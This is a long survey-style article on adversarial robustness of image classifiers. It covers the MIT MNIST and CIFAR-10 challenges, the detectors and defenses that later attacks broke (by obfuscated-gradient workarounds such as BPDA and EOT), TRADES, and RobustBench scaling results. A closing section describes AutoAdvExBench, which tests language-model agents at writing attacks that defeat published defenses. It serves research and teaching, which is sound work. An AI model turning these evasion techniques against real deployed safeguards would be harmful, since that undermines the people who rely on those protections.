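Training a network for provable robustness can nearly close the gap between proven accuracy and accuracy under attack at the challenge's limit of 0.3. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network by Huan Zhang and colleagues whose accuracy at that limit is proven to be at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, leaving only 64 images that were neither misclassified under attack nor proven robust. The proven minimum is more than five points above the highest accuracy the challenge model could still have.

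### Why the accuracy fell so little

Accuracy fell little further partly because the organizers' own attacks were already strong. On MNIST, where they used 50 restarts, everyone else's attacks lowered accuracy by only another 1.62 points, compared with 3.04 points on CIFAR-10, where the organizers had not used restarts.

The best-supported explanation for why the models held up is that they had trained against an attack close in strength to the ones testers used later. The most direct evidence is the MIT group's own comparison, in which networks trained on FGSM examples failed completely against PGD, but PGD-trained networks with the same architecture did not. Exact results on small networks also show that iterative attacks usually come close to the true optimum. They can still miss adversarial examples, especially at a limit of 0.3, where PGD missed 12% of the vulnerable images on one of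 Tjeng's networks.

The MIT group's explanation was that the loss peaks in each box have similar heights, so it matters little which one an attack finds. The evidence is moderate on CIFAR-10 and weak on MNIST. The experiment covered only five images per dataset, and restarts strengthened attacks on MNIST, where they would have added almost nothing if all the peaks had been equally useful to an attacker. The exact searches also found nearby adversarial examples that gradient attacks repeatedly missed.

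There may also be few errors left to find. On CIFAR-10, the agreement between AutoAttack, MultiTargeted and ODI supports this, but no proof at a limit of 8 comes close to confirming it, even for a small network. On MNIST, attacks with and without gradients agreed to within four images, and the verified substitute network shows that attacks can find nearly all errors on a PGD-trained network at a limit of 0.3. However, the substitute is less robust than the challenge model, on which attackers were still finding new errors in 2021. Accuracy on MNIST is therefore more likely to fall by another few tenths of a point than to collapse, but only a proof could rule out a collapse.

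## Defenses that collapsed under the same kind of testing

Outside attackers lowered the challenge models' accuracy by only a few percentage points. Many other defenses from the same years lost nearly all their accuracy, often to attacks described in a single paper. Their designers had usually tested them against existing attacks, as Mądry's group had done, and had reported results that looked at least as good as the group's.

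### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The method has four steps:

1. Train a first network, but divide its scores by a large number T, called the temperature, before softmax converts them to probabilities.
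2. Record the probabilities that this network gives each training image, for example 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing its scores by T.
4. Use the second network without the division.

The designers expected this to make the network smoother, and they found that it shrank the gradients an attacker needs by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

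Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the small gradients to a simpler cause, the size of the network's scores. If an ordinary network is confident when the correct class leads its rival by 5, a network distilled at T = 100 has to learn a lead of 500 to express the same confidence, because its scores are divided by 100 during training. Once that division is removed, a lead of 500 makes the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. Consistent with this account, the absolute values of a network's ten scores added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and to 482 with it.

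An attacker can undo the effect by dividing the scores by 100 before computing the gradient. With this change and two smaller ones, the attack that had succeeded on 0.45% of MNIST images produced the attacker's chosen wrong digit on 96.4%, altering about 36 pixels per image. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner had adapted it to distilled networks, so the difference does not prove that distillation made the network weaker.

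In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distilled networks also withstood FGSM. In their longer paper on evaluating robustness, Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM still failed after they rescaled the scores, for reasons they could not explain. But their own attacks succeeded on every image, so withstanding FGSM was of little use. When they made the MNIST network give a randomly chosen wrong digit, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.18, compared with 0.16 for an ordinary network. Both figures are far below the challenge's limit of 0.3.

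Raising the temperature did not strengthen the defense. It had seemed to with the older attack, whose success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and about 0.5% at T = 100. With the new attack, the distance to the nearest adversarial example was unrelated to the temperature (correlation −0.05).

### Ten detectors

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers and bypassed all of them. They considered three kinds of attacker: one who does not know that a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but not the trained detector's weights.

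Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who was unaware of them. One detector, which reads the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network, caught 99% of the examples made with FGSM and another simple attack, but only 81% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. It also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

To get past a detector they knew, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into one function. They gave the ten digits an eleventh rival, "adversarial", with the score

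(detector's output + 1) × (highest digit score).

The detector's output is positive when it classifies an image as adversarial. If the highest digit score is 8 and the detector's output is 0.5, the eleventh class scores 12 and the image is flagged. If an attacker lowers the output to −0.25, the eleventh class scores only 6, and the image is classified as a digit. An ordinary attack on this combined function evaded one MNIST detector on every image, with changes about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

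Another detector identified adversarial MNIST images by the little grey that standard attacks leave at the edges, where pixels are almost always black. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the edges unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the method found no difference between ordinary and adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner therefore advised against testing a defense on MNIST alone.

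Carlini and Wagner called only one detector "not completely broken". It runs the classifier many times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. Their first attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They then looked for changes that fooled many copies of the network at once, each with different units switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, these changes had to be about five times as large as usual, but they were still too small to see.

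### Nine defenses at one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The MIT group's paper was one of them. In seven of the nine defenses, they found obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from how a defense is built. They broke six of these defenses completely and one partially.

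The table lists what each defense's designers claimed and the accuracy that remained after testing. A limit of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to the CIFAR-10 challenge's limit of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A dash means that Athalye and colleagues cite no comparable claim.

| Defense | Obfuscated gradients | Dataset and limit | Claimed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
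| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | shattered | ImageNet, ℓ2 limit | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
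| Defense-GAN | vanishing | MNIST, ℓ2 limit | over 95% | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |
| PGD adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 47% | 47% |

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because some step of the defense has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, with a one for each tenth it exceeds. The code stays the same until the value passes 0.70, then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

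Athalye and colleagues got around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real defense but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the discontinuous step. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each jump with a ramp. A step such as JPEG compression returns nearly the same image it received, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if that step changed nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each iteration but accurate enough for the attack to work over many iterations.

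The thermometer paper already contained a warning sign, because examples transferred from another adversarially trained model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%.

**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that behave randomly. One such defense scales each image to a random size and pads it with a random border, so a gradient computed for one size and position may be useless for the next. Its designers had attacked a small fixed set of these patterns and described an attack on a much larger set as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which draws new random choices at every step and averages the gradients. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten of ten trials. Another defense, stochastic activation pruning,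 randomly switches off units inside the network. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step, and averaging gradients over ten draws was enough to defeat it.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defense runs a long calculation before it classifies. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN try to clean an image by replacing it with a similar one that looks more like the training data. The gradient must pass back through every step of the search for that replacement, and it can shrink to nothing or grow without limit along the way. BPDA avoids this problem for PixelDefend. For Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues searched only among images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged if it worked perfectly. They found adversarial examples at about 1.5 times the distance an undefended network required, but Defense-GAN's imperfect cleaning altered these examples enough that they no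 longer fooled the classifier. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images, so Defense-GAN is counted as the only partial break.

Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an image's neighbors are spread around it. Its designers proposed it for studying adversarial examples, not as a defense. Athalye and colleagues defeated a detector based on it without any special technique. They made high-confidence adversarial examples without considering the detector, and it classified 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

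### What the same study found for PGD training

Athalye and colleagues could not lower the model's accuracy below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues had reported under their own attacks. They concluded that PGD adversarial training does not obfuscate gradients, and noted that Mądry's group had already checked for every warning sign on Athalye's list.

This conclusion covers CIFAR-10 only. Athalye and colleagues never tested the MNIST model, because when a defense claimed robustness on MNIST and another dataset, they attacked it only on the other one. An attack that makes random square changes later beat PGD with 50 restarts on that model. Passing the checks is also weak evidence. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers had come to treat the list as sufficient, although some defenses that obfuscate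 gradients do not show the signs. Later attacks provide better evidence for the CIFAR-10 model, since they used many more steps and different losses but lowered its accuracy by only about three more points.

The other defense that kept its claimed accuracy, cascade adversarial training, is related to the MIT method. It uses an iterative attack on one network to make examples, then trains a second network on these and on one-step examples. Its designers had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only 16% accuracy at a limit of 0.015, where PGD training keeps more than 70%. Matching a claimed accuracy on re-testing is therefore a poor measure of robustness by itself, because a weak defense can do it if the claim is low.

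### Adversarial logit pairing, a close relative that failed

Defenses that trained on adversarial examples could fail too. In 2018 Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing for ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10's. They reported 27.9% accuracy against attacks that aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class and could change each pixel value by up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. They measured only 1.5% for the MIT group's method.

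Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced the defense's accuracy under attack from 27.9% to 0.6%. Their attack was ordinary PGD with more steps. Running the designers' own test code for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy considerably, and the final attack used up to 1,000. It made the network give the attacker's chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. When any wrong answer counted as a success for the attack, accuracy was 0.1%.

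The method resembles PGD training but minimizes something else:

L(θ, x, y) + λ · D( f(x), f(x + δ*) ).

The first term is the loss on the original image. In the second, f gives the network's scores, D measures how far apart two lists of scores are, δ* is the perturbation the training attack found, and λ is the term's weight. Engstrom and colleagues point out two departures from the min-max objective. First, the main term is the loss on clean images, whereas the MIT group trained its networks only on attacked ones. Second, the training attack pushes each image towards one chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss as far as possible. A network can learn to resist a push from "dog" towards "airplane" while a push towards "cat" still works.

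Plots of the loss around individual images suggest that the network instead learned to make the loss sometimes lower close to the image and bumpier than on an undefended network. PGD therefore needed more steps to climb it, but still reduced both networks to roughly 0% accuracy at a limit of 16.

Engstrom and colleagues attacked the models that the designers had released, but the designers told them that the published figures came from other, unreleased models. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested the method in several settings and reached the milder conclusion that it may add some robustness, particularly in combination with adversarial training, but much less than its designers had claimed. The designers had also proposed two variants that need less computation, which pair or shrink scores without using adversarial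 examples, but these only made the attacker's search harder.

### Thirteen defenses in 2020

By 2020 most designers tried to break their own defenses with attacks adapted to them. Hardly any had done so in 2017, and about a third had in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether this had solved the problem. They picked thirteen defenses, each illustrating a different idea, from three leading conferences and reported on all of them. All thirteen were much less robust than their designers had claimed, and most were no better than an undefended network. The designers acknowledged the results in all but one case, where nobody replied.

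The successful attacks required only existing techniques. Most were close to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss, and were simpler than those the defenses' designers had tried.

**k-Winners-Take-All** is designed to break gradients. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs, in this case the top tenth, and sets the others to zero. If a layer keeps only one of two outputs, 5.0 and 4.9 become 5.0 and 0. Raising the second output to 5.1 turns the pair into 0 and 5.1, so a tiny change in the image can make the scores jump. The gradient is correct only in the small region between two jumps and can't be used to predict the scores outside it.

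On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8, the designers had reported 13.1% accuracy for the defense alone and 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the defense alone and 0.16% with adversarial training. As their main evidence against gradient masking, the designers had cited the poor performance of transferred examples. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

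**Error-correcting codes** use several networks, each trained to answer a different yes-or-no question about the image. The answers form a string of digits, and the defense picks the class whose assigned string is closest. The designers had reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 57% at a limit of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. They took the fall in accuracy as the limit rose as evidence that they were not masking gradients, but accuracy that high at 0.5 is possible only if the attack is failing.

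The fault was in the code, which squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1 and then took logarithms, making the gradients numerically unstable. When Tramèr and colleagues removed these steps and used the CW loss, accuracy fell below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five restarts per class, brought it below 5%.

"The Odds are Odd" proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the classifier's scores change in an unusual way. The paper reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. The detector works against standard attacks because the images they produce are abnormal in one of two ways. PGD produces images that the classifier is far too confident about, and attacks that look for the smallest change stop so close to the decision boundary that a little noise undoes them.

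Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image of another class and altered the image under attack until its scores matched that image's scores. The classifier then responded to the altered image much as it would to a normal image of the wrong class. The detector caught 17% of these examples, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise and required more computation. When the attackers also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

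### Fewer adversarial examples, or harder ones to find

The four-pixel classifier from earlier shows the difference between the models that withstood attack and most of those that did not. Its score on the example image is 0.3, and an attacker can shift that by 6ε, enough to change the classification whenever ε is above 0.05.

Suppose a defender multiplies all the weights by 1,000, which is roughly what distillation does to a network's scores. The score rises from 0.3 to 300, and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, so FGSM and PGD do nothing. But an attacker with a limit of ε can shift the score by 6,000ε, so any ε above 0.05 is still enough to change the answer, just as it was before the scaling.

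The adversarial training update worked out earlier, by contrast, raised the score to 0.87 and lowered the largest possible shift to 5.89ε, while leaving the gradient just as easy to follow. An attacker now needs an ε of about 0.15, three times as much as before, and no better search method can reduce that.

Adversarial training can lower a deep network's loss only at the points that the training attack finds. If those points are close to the worst ones, few adversarial examples remain. Otherwise, training can lower the loss by making adversarial examples harder for that attack to find, as happened in the MIT group's networks trained on FGSM examples.

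Two of the re-tested defenses added a component to the MIT method, which makes them close to controlled experiments on the effect of that component. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under attack, and k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training kept 0.16%, compared with 47% for the MIT network alone. Both additions hindered the attack used in training, so the networks never learned from the examples that a better attack would have supplied. Tramèr and colleagues describe this as a recurring fault. PixelDefend did not hinder the training attack, and Athalye and colleagues found that an adversarially trained classifier was exactly as robust with it as without it.

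Several detectors failed even though their gradients were usable. They relied on traits of the examples that particular attacks produced, such as grey borders or excessive confidence, so an attacker only had to avoid those traits. As with the defenses that had broken gradients, adversarial examples still existed within the allowed perturbations. The MNIST challenge model is a mixed case, because its thresholds removed many adversarial examples but also made some of the remaining ones harder for gradient attacks to find.

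### Whether the comparison is fair

The defenses in these studies used different datasets and limits, so not all of the results can be compared directly. For example, 0% accuracy on ImageNet is not necessarily worse than 47% on CIFAR-10. However, seven defenses that did not use adversarial training were tested under the CIFAR-10 challenge's conditions, with ℓ∞ attacks at a limit of 8: thermometer encoding, local intrinsic dimensionality, stochastic activation pruning, PixelDefend, k-Winners-Take-All, error-correcting codes and a defense with a new training loss, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to under 0.5%. None of the seven kept more than 9% accuracy, while the MIT network kept 47% in the 2018 study and 44% after the strongest later attacks.

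The challenge models' results cover only small images. On ImageNet, Kannan's group had measured only 1.5% accuracy for the MIT method, at twice the perturbation limit used for CIFAR-10. Engstrom and colleagues repeat that figure without checking it. Athalye and colleagues also noted that adversarial training was hard to carry out at ImageNet scale.

The attacks were also unequal, since each failed defense faced an attack designed for it. A PGD-trained network requires less tailoring because it has no encoder, random step or detector to get around, so running PGD on the network's loss already attacks the whole defense. Attackers still tried hard to find something better. If anything, the other defenses got less attention, because one team broke each of them in a single paper.

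Some of the attackers had connections to the MIT group, which deserves some weight. Athalye, Engstrom and Ilyas also worked at MIT, and Mądry co-wrote the 2020 study, which did not include his own defense. But the most persistent attacks on the challenge models came from groups elsewhere, including DeepMind and Stanford.

The most serious objection is that the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack was low to begin with. It already failed on 53% of images, so it could not lose 80 points, and its designers never made a claim strong enough to be dramatically refuted. Comparing the remaining accuracy avoids part of this problem, because the model kept 44%, far above the 0% to 9% that the other defenses kept without adversarial training. But a model that an attacker can fool on more than half of its inputs is still insecure, however stable the measurement. The objection does not apply to MNIST,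 where accuracy under attack started near 90%, leaving room for a large drop, and fell by less than two points.

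## Adversarial training and public leaderboards after the challenges

The CIFAR-10 challenge model misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Researchers have since raised accuracy on such images to almost 74% at the same perturbation limit, mostly by continuing to use adversarial training, but with more images and larger networks. A shared ranking of about a hundred models has also largely replaced contests to attack single models.

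### TRADES

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) divided a classifier's errors under attack into natural errors, on images it gets wrong even without an attack, and boundary errors, on images it gets right until an attacker pushes them across the boundary between two answers. Their training method, TRADES, lets the defender choose how much weight to give each kind.

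Natural accuracy and robust accuracy can conflict. For example, a line from 0 to 1 can be divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no natural errors, but its robust accuracy is zero because an attacker can push any point into the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack.

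For each image x with label y, TRADES minimizes

L( f(x), y ) + β · max over x′ of L( f(x), f(x′) ),

where f gives the network's probabilities and x′ is any image in the box around x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image. The second grows as the prediction for the altered image moves away from the prediction for the original, whatever the correct label is. Suppose a network gives "7" a probability of 80% on the original digit and 40% on the worst altered version, with "1" taking the rest. The first term is 0.22, and the second, before weighting, is 0.84. The second would fall to 0.50, its minimum for this prediction, if the attack no longer changed the probabilities.

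PGD finds the altered image, as in the MIT method. On CIFAR-10 it took ten steps of about 1.8 each and could change each pixel value by at most about 7.9, on the 0 to 255 scale. The search has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the original image, because at the original itself the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

TRADES resembles adversarial logit pairing, the ImageNet defense whose accuracy under attack fell to 0.6%, since both penalize differences between the model's outputs on an image and on its altered copy. In TRADES, the attack maximizes the same difference that the weight update then reduces, whereas logit pairing used different measures for the attack and the penalty.

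Raising β makes a network more robust but less accurate on images that haven't been attacked. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on a small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under PGD rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, and accuracy without an attack fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. On MNIST, the same change lowered accuracy without an attack by only 0.25 percentage points.

With a wide network like the challenge's and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for the MIT model. Its accuracy on unmodified images was 2.4 points lower. TRADES also placed first among 1,995 submissions in the robust-model track of the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Fooling it took image changes that were, on average, 11.41% larger than those needed to fool the runner-up.

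### Attack leaderboards for TRADES

Zhang and colleagues released their MNIST and CIFAR-10 models and opened a leaderboard for each, with nearly the same limits and file format as the MIT challenges. They published the weights at the start, whereas the MIT challenges had initially kept them secret. The table shows the main results.

| Attack | Entrant | Date | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
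| PGD, 40 or 20 steps | organizers | – | 96.07% | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | organizers | – | 95.60% | 56.43% |
| FAB | Francesco Croce | June 2019 | 93.33% | 53.44% |
| MultiTargeted | Sven Gowal | October 2019 | – | 53.07% |
| PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | Yusuke Tashiro | February 2020 | – | 53.01% |
| Square Attack | Maksym Andriushchenko | March 2020 | 92.58% | – |
| EWR-PGD | Ye Liu | December 2020 | 92.47% | 52.92% |
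| ITA | Hong Lei | August 2021 | 92.46% | 53.85% |

Accuracy fell by 3.6 points on MNIST and 3.7 on CIFAR-10, so the published figures were moderately too high. On CIFAR-10, increasing PGD from 20 to 1,000 steps fooled the model on only 18 more images, while FAB fooled it on another 299. The organizers' attack had needed a different objective, and more computation could not make up for that. Entries after MultiTargeted fooled the model on only 15 more images. *LAFEAT*, an attack that uses the values inside a network's intermediate layers, matched the top CIFAR-10 entry.

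On MNIST, Square Attack fooled the model on 302 more images than 1,000 steps of PGD did. The MIT group's MNIST model had shown the same pattern, so changing the training loss did not make gradients reliable on this dataset.

On CIFAR-10, TRADES led the MIT method by 9.6 points when Zhang's group published it, and by 8.9 points under the strongest attacks on both models. Its MNIST lead, 92.46% against 88.00%, is weaker evidence for the TRADES loss, because Zhang's group used a larger network. When the group trained that larger network with the MIT method, the network reached 96.01% accuracy under 40-step PGD, almost the same as with TRADES.

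### From contests to a standing ranking

The contest format did not become standard practice for defense papers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) observed in *RobustBench* that developers of new attacks usually tested them on the MIT and TRADES models. These were only two models per dataset, and some attacks might already have been overfitted to them. Gowal, Tashiro and Croce had indeed competed on both the MIT and TRADES leaderboards. A website called RobustML invited outsiders to test any published defense, but too few did.

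RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack on every model they list, without waiting for volunteers or relying on the people who trained it, and then invite stronger attacks. Each entry lists the model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached. The original paper covered more than 120 evaluations and offered over 80 models for download, so an attacker no longer has to judge a method by its results on only two networks.

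To keep one standard test meaningful, the maintainers admit only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- Their gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero. Otherwise most of AutoAttack fails, and the remaining gradient-free attack is usually weaker.
- They give the same output every time for the same image. With a random classifier, even the definition of robust accuracy becomes unclear.
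- They do not run an optimization procedure while classifying. Computing gradients through one is very expensive or impossible, so a tester has to design a separate attack.

These conditions exclude much the same constructions that Athalye and colleagues had found to cause obfuscated gradients. They may also exclude a new kind of defense that works. Croce's group acknowledges this bias and has promised to relax the rules if someone finds a reliable general test. The restriction seems reasonable given how many such defenses had failed, but a ranking of admitted models cannot show whether excluded approaches could do better.

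AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness even of models admitted to RobustBench. Three entries on the leaderboard add one of two components to a network that someone else had already trained adversarially. One component, MeanSparse, flattens small deviations of the network's internal values from their average. The other is a block that treats classification as a process settling towards a stable point.

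| Component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on a 2024 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable-point block, on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component seemed to add between one and five points. Each modified model did worse than its original network when tested with attacks designed for the modified model or with examples transferred from the original. MeanSparse would lead the ranking without the second column.

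### CIFAR-10 accuracy since 2017

In late 2020, the MIT model ranked 29th of 46 entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. By April 2026, it ranked 79th of 99. Nineteen other defenses still ranked below it, including four with less than 2% accuracy under attack. The table lists the main advances at a limit of 8 (7.9 for TRADES).

| Year | Main change | Images beyond CIFAR-10 | No attack | Under attack |
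|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | MIT challenge model | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Additional photographs | photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Early stopping | none | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| 2020 | Larger network | photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Synthetic images | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Better image generator | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
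| 2024 | More images, larger network | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The share of images that an attacker can turn into errors has fallen from 56% to 26%. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, to within about a percentage point of the undefended network on the same list. Zhang's group had described a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, which is clear in their measurements for a fixed set of training images, but adding more images improved both.

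Early stopping was the simplest of these changes. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), by Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, studied robust overfitting, the loss of robustness late in training, and recommended stopping before it sets in. Their network scored 53.42%, slightly above TRADES, without a new loss function. It was twice as wide as the TRADES network, so early stopping may not explain the whole gain over 2017. In Cevher's lecture figures, however, training to the end lowered the score by nearly seven points, which suggests that early stopping explains a good part of the gain.

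A defender needs a way to decide when to stop training. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a later recipe that sets aside 1,024 training images, attacks them with 40-step PGD after every pass through the data, and keeps the weights that perform best on them. Choosing the weights on the test images instead would inflate the reported accuracy.

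Extra images address the cause of the overfitting, since the MIT group's wide network had fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly. The second term of the TRADES loss needs no labels, so Zhang's group had suggested training on unlabelled images. In 2020, one group trained the same 70-layer design both ways and reached 65.87% with additional images and 57.14% without them.

Defenders then no longer needed new photographs, because a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures, can produce as many synthetic images as they want. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so 50 million synthetic ones are a thousand times as many. Image quality also matters. On the 70-layer design, 50 million images from a better generator gave 4.6 points more than 100 million older ones.

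Wu's group measured the effect by varying the share of synthetic images while keeping the rest of the training the same. They trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate.

| Synthetic share of training images | No attack | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
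| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

A network trained only on synthetic images did almost as well as one trained on the best mixture of real and synthetic images. Synthetic images would probably help other networks less, because the experiment used a transformer, and transformers overfit small datasets more than convolutional networks do.

Larger networks are more robust when there are enough training images. With 100 million synthetic images, the RobustBench entries from one 2021 paper reached a robust accuracy of 58.50% with an 18-layer network, 63.38% with a wide 28-layer network and 66.10% with the 70-layer design. Wu's group found that longer training also helped. Their smaller transformer reached 71.31% under AutoAttack after 2,000 passes and 72.52% after 6,000, while a larger one reached 72.17% after 2,000 passes and 74.97% after 10,000. They used the final weights each time, without early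 stopping, and robustness was still rising when a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone would have been getting worse.

The 74.97% is the highest of these results, but the group measured it itself, and the model was not on RobustBench's list in April 2026. The group claims a 3.9-point improvement over the previous best, but it compared its model with a 2023 entry. Its lead over the 2024 model is only 1.3 points.

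### The attack used in training

The leading methods still train against PGD or a very similar attack. Wu's group used TRADES with ten PGD steps, three more than the MIT group had used on CIFAR-10 in 2017. RobustBench lists the 2024 leader as adversarially trained too. Between 2017 and 2024, the images, the networks and the length of training changed much more than the attack used in training.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) starts from adversarial training with up to 50 million synthetic images and also uses the diffusion model's internal representations as a training signal. It reports gains in ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a component that strengthens some of a network's internal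 signals and weakens others. This component raised an adversarially trained 18-layer network's accuracy against a combination of attacks by 4.99 points. Such a gain needs more caution than one from extra data, because MeanSparse also altered internal signals and its gains disappeared under attacks designed for it.

Some researchers are looking for a different approach, as the title of *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) shows, but that paper also treats RobustBench as the reference benchmark and AutoAttack as its standard tool.

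### A ceiling below 100%

The 2024 leader came from a study of how much scaling could improve robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarizes such work on CIFAR-10, in which robustness rose with network and dataset size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people.

If 90% is the ceiling, researchers have covered about two thirds of the distance from the 2017 model. The remaining third will probably take much more data and computation, since going from 50 million to 300 million synthetic images and using a deeper network added three points. The 90% figure is extrapolated well beyond any measured result, and it depends on the quality of the synthetic images, since poor ones limit what scaling can achieve. Still, it suggests that the problem Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST, where a change within the limit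 can alter the right answer, also exists to some extent at the much smaller CIFAR-10 limit.

All of these accuracies are upper bounds on true robust accuracy. One small network on the RobustBench list also has a proven lower bound of 32.24% at this perturbation limit. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

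### AI agents as attackers

RobustBench automated the standard attacks, but someone still has to design an attack when a defense makes them fail. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this. These agents are language models that can write and run code, look at the results and try again.

The team searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 sufficiently different defenses with public code. Most would not run even after several hours of manual work, often because they relied on outdated software. The final set has 51 working implementations from 46 papers, along with 24 simplified defenses from a course that teaches people how to attack them. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images and has to return altered versions of the images. The perturbation limits match those of the MIT challenges. An attack succeeds if it reduces the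 defense's accuracy to less than half its original value.

The agents tried to run each defense, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM and then extend the attack to PGD. In the first round of tests, the best agent on real defenses used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defenses running correctly, made 22 differentiable, and attacked 13 successfully with FGSM and 11 with PGD. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found a proper way around them, a step for which Athalye and colleagues had devised methods in 2018. Giving the agent the published attack paper did not help much.

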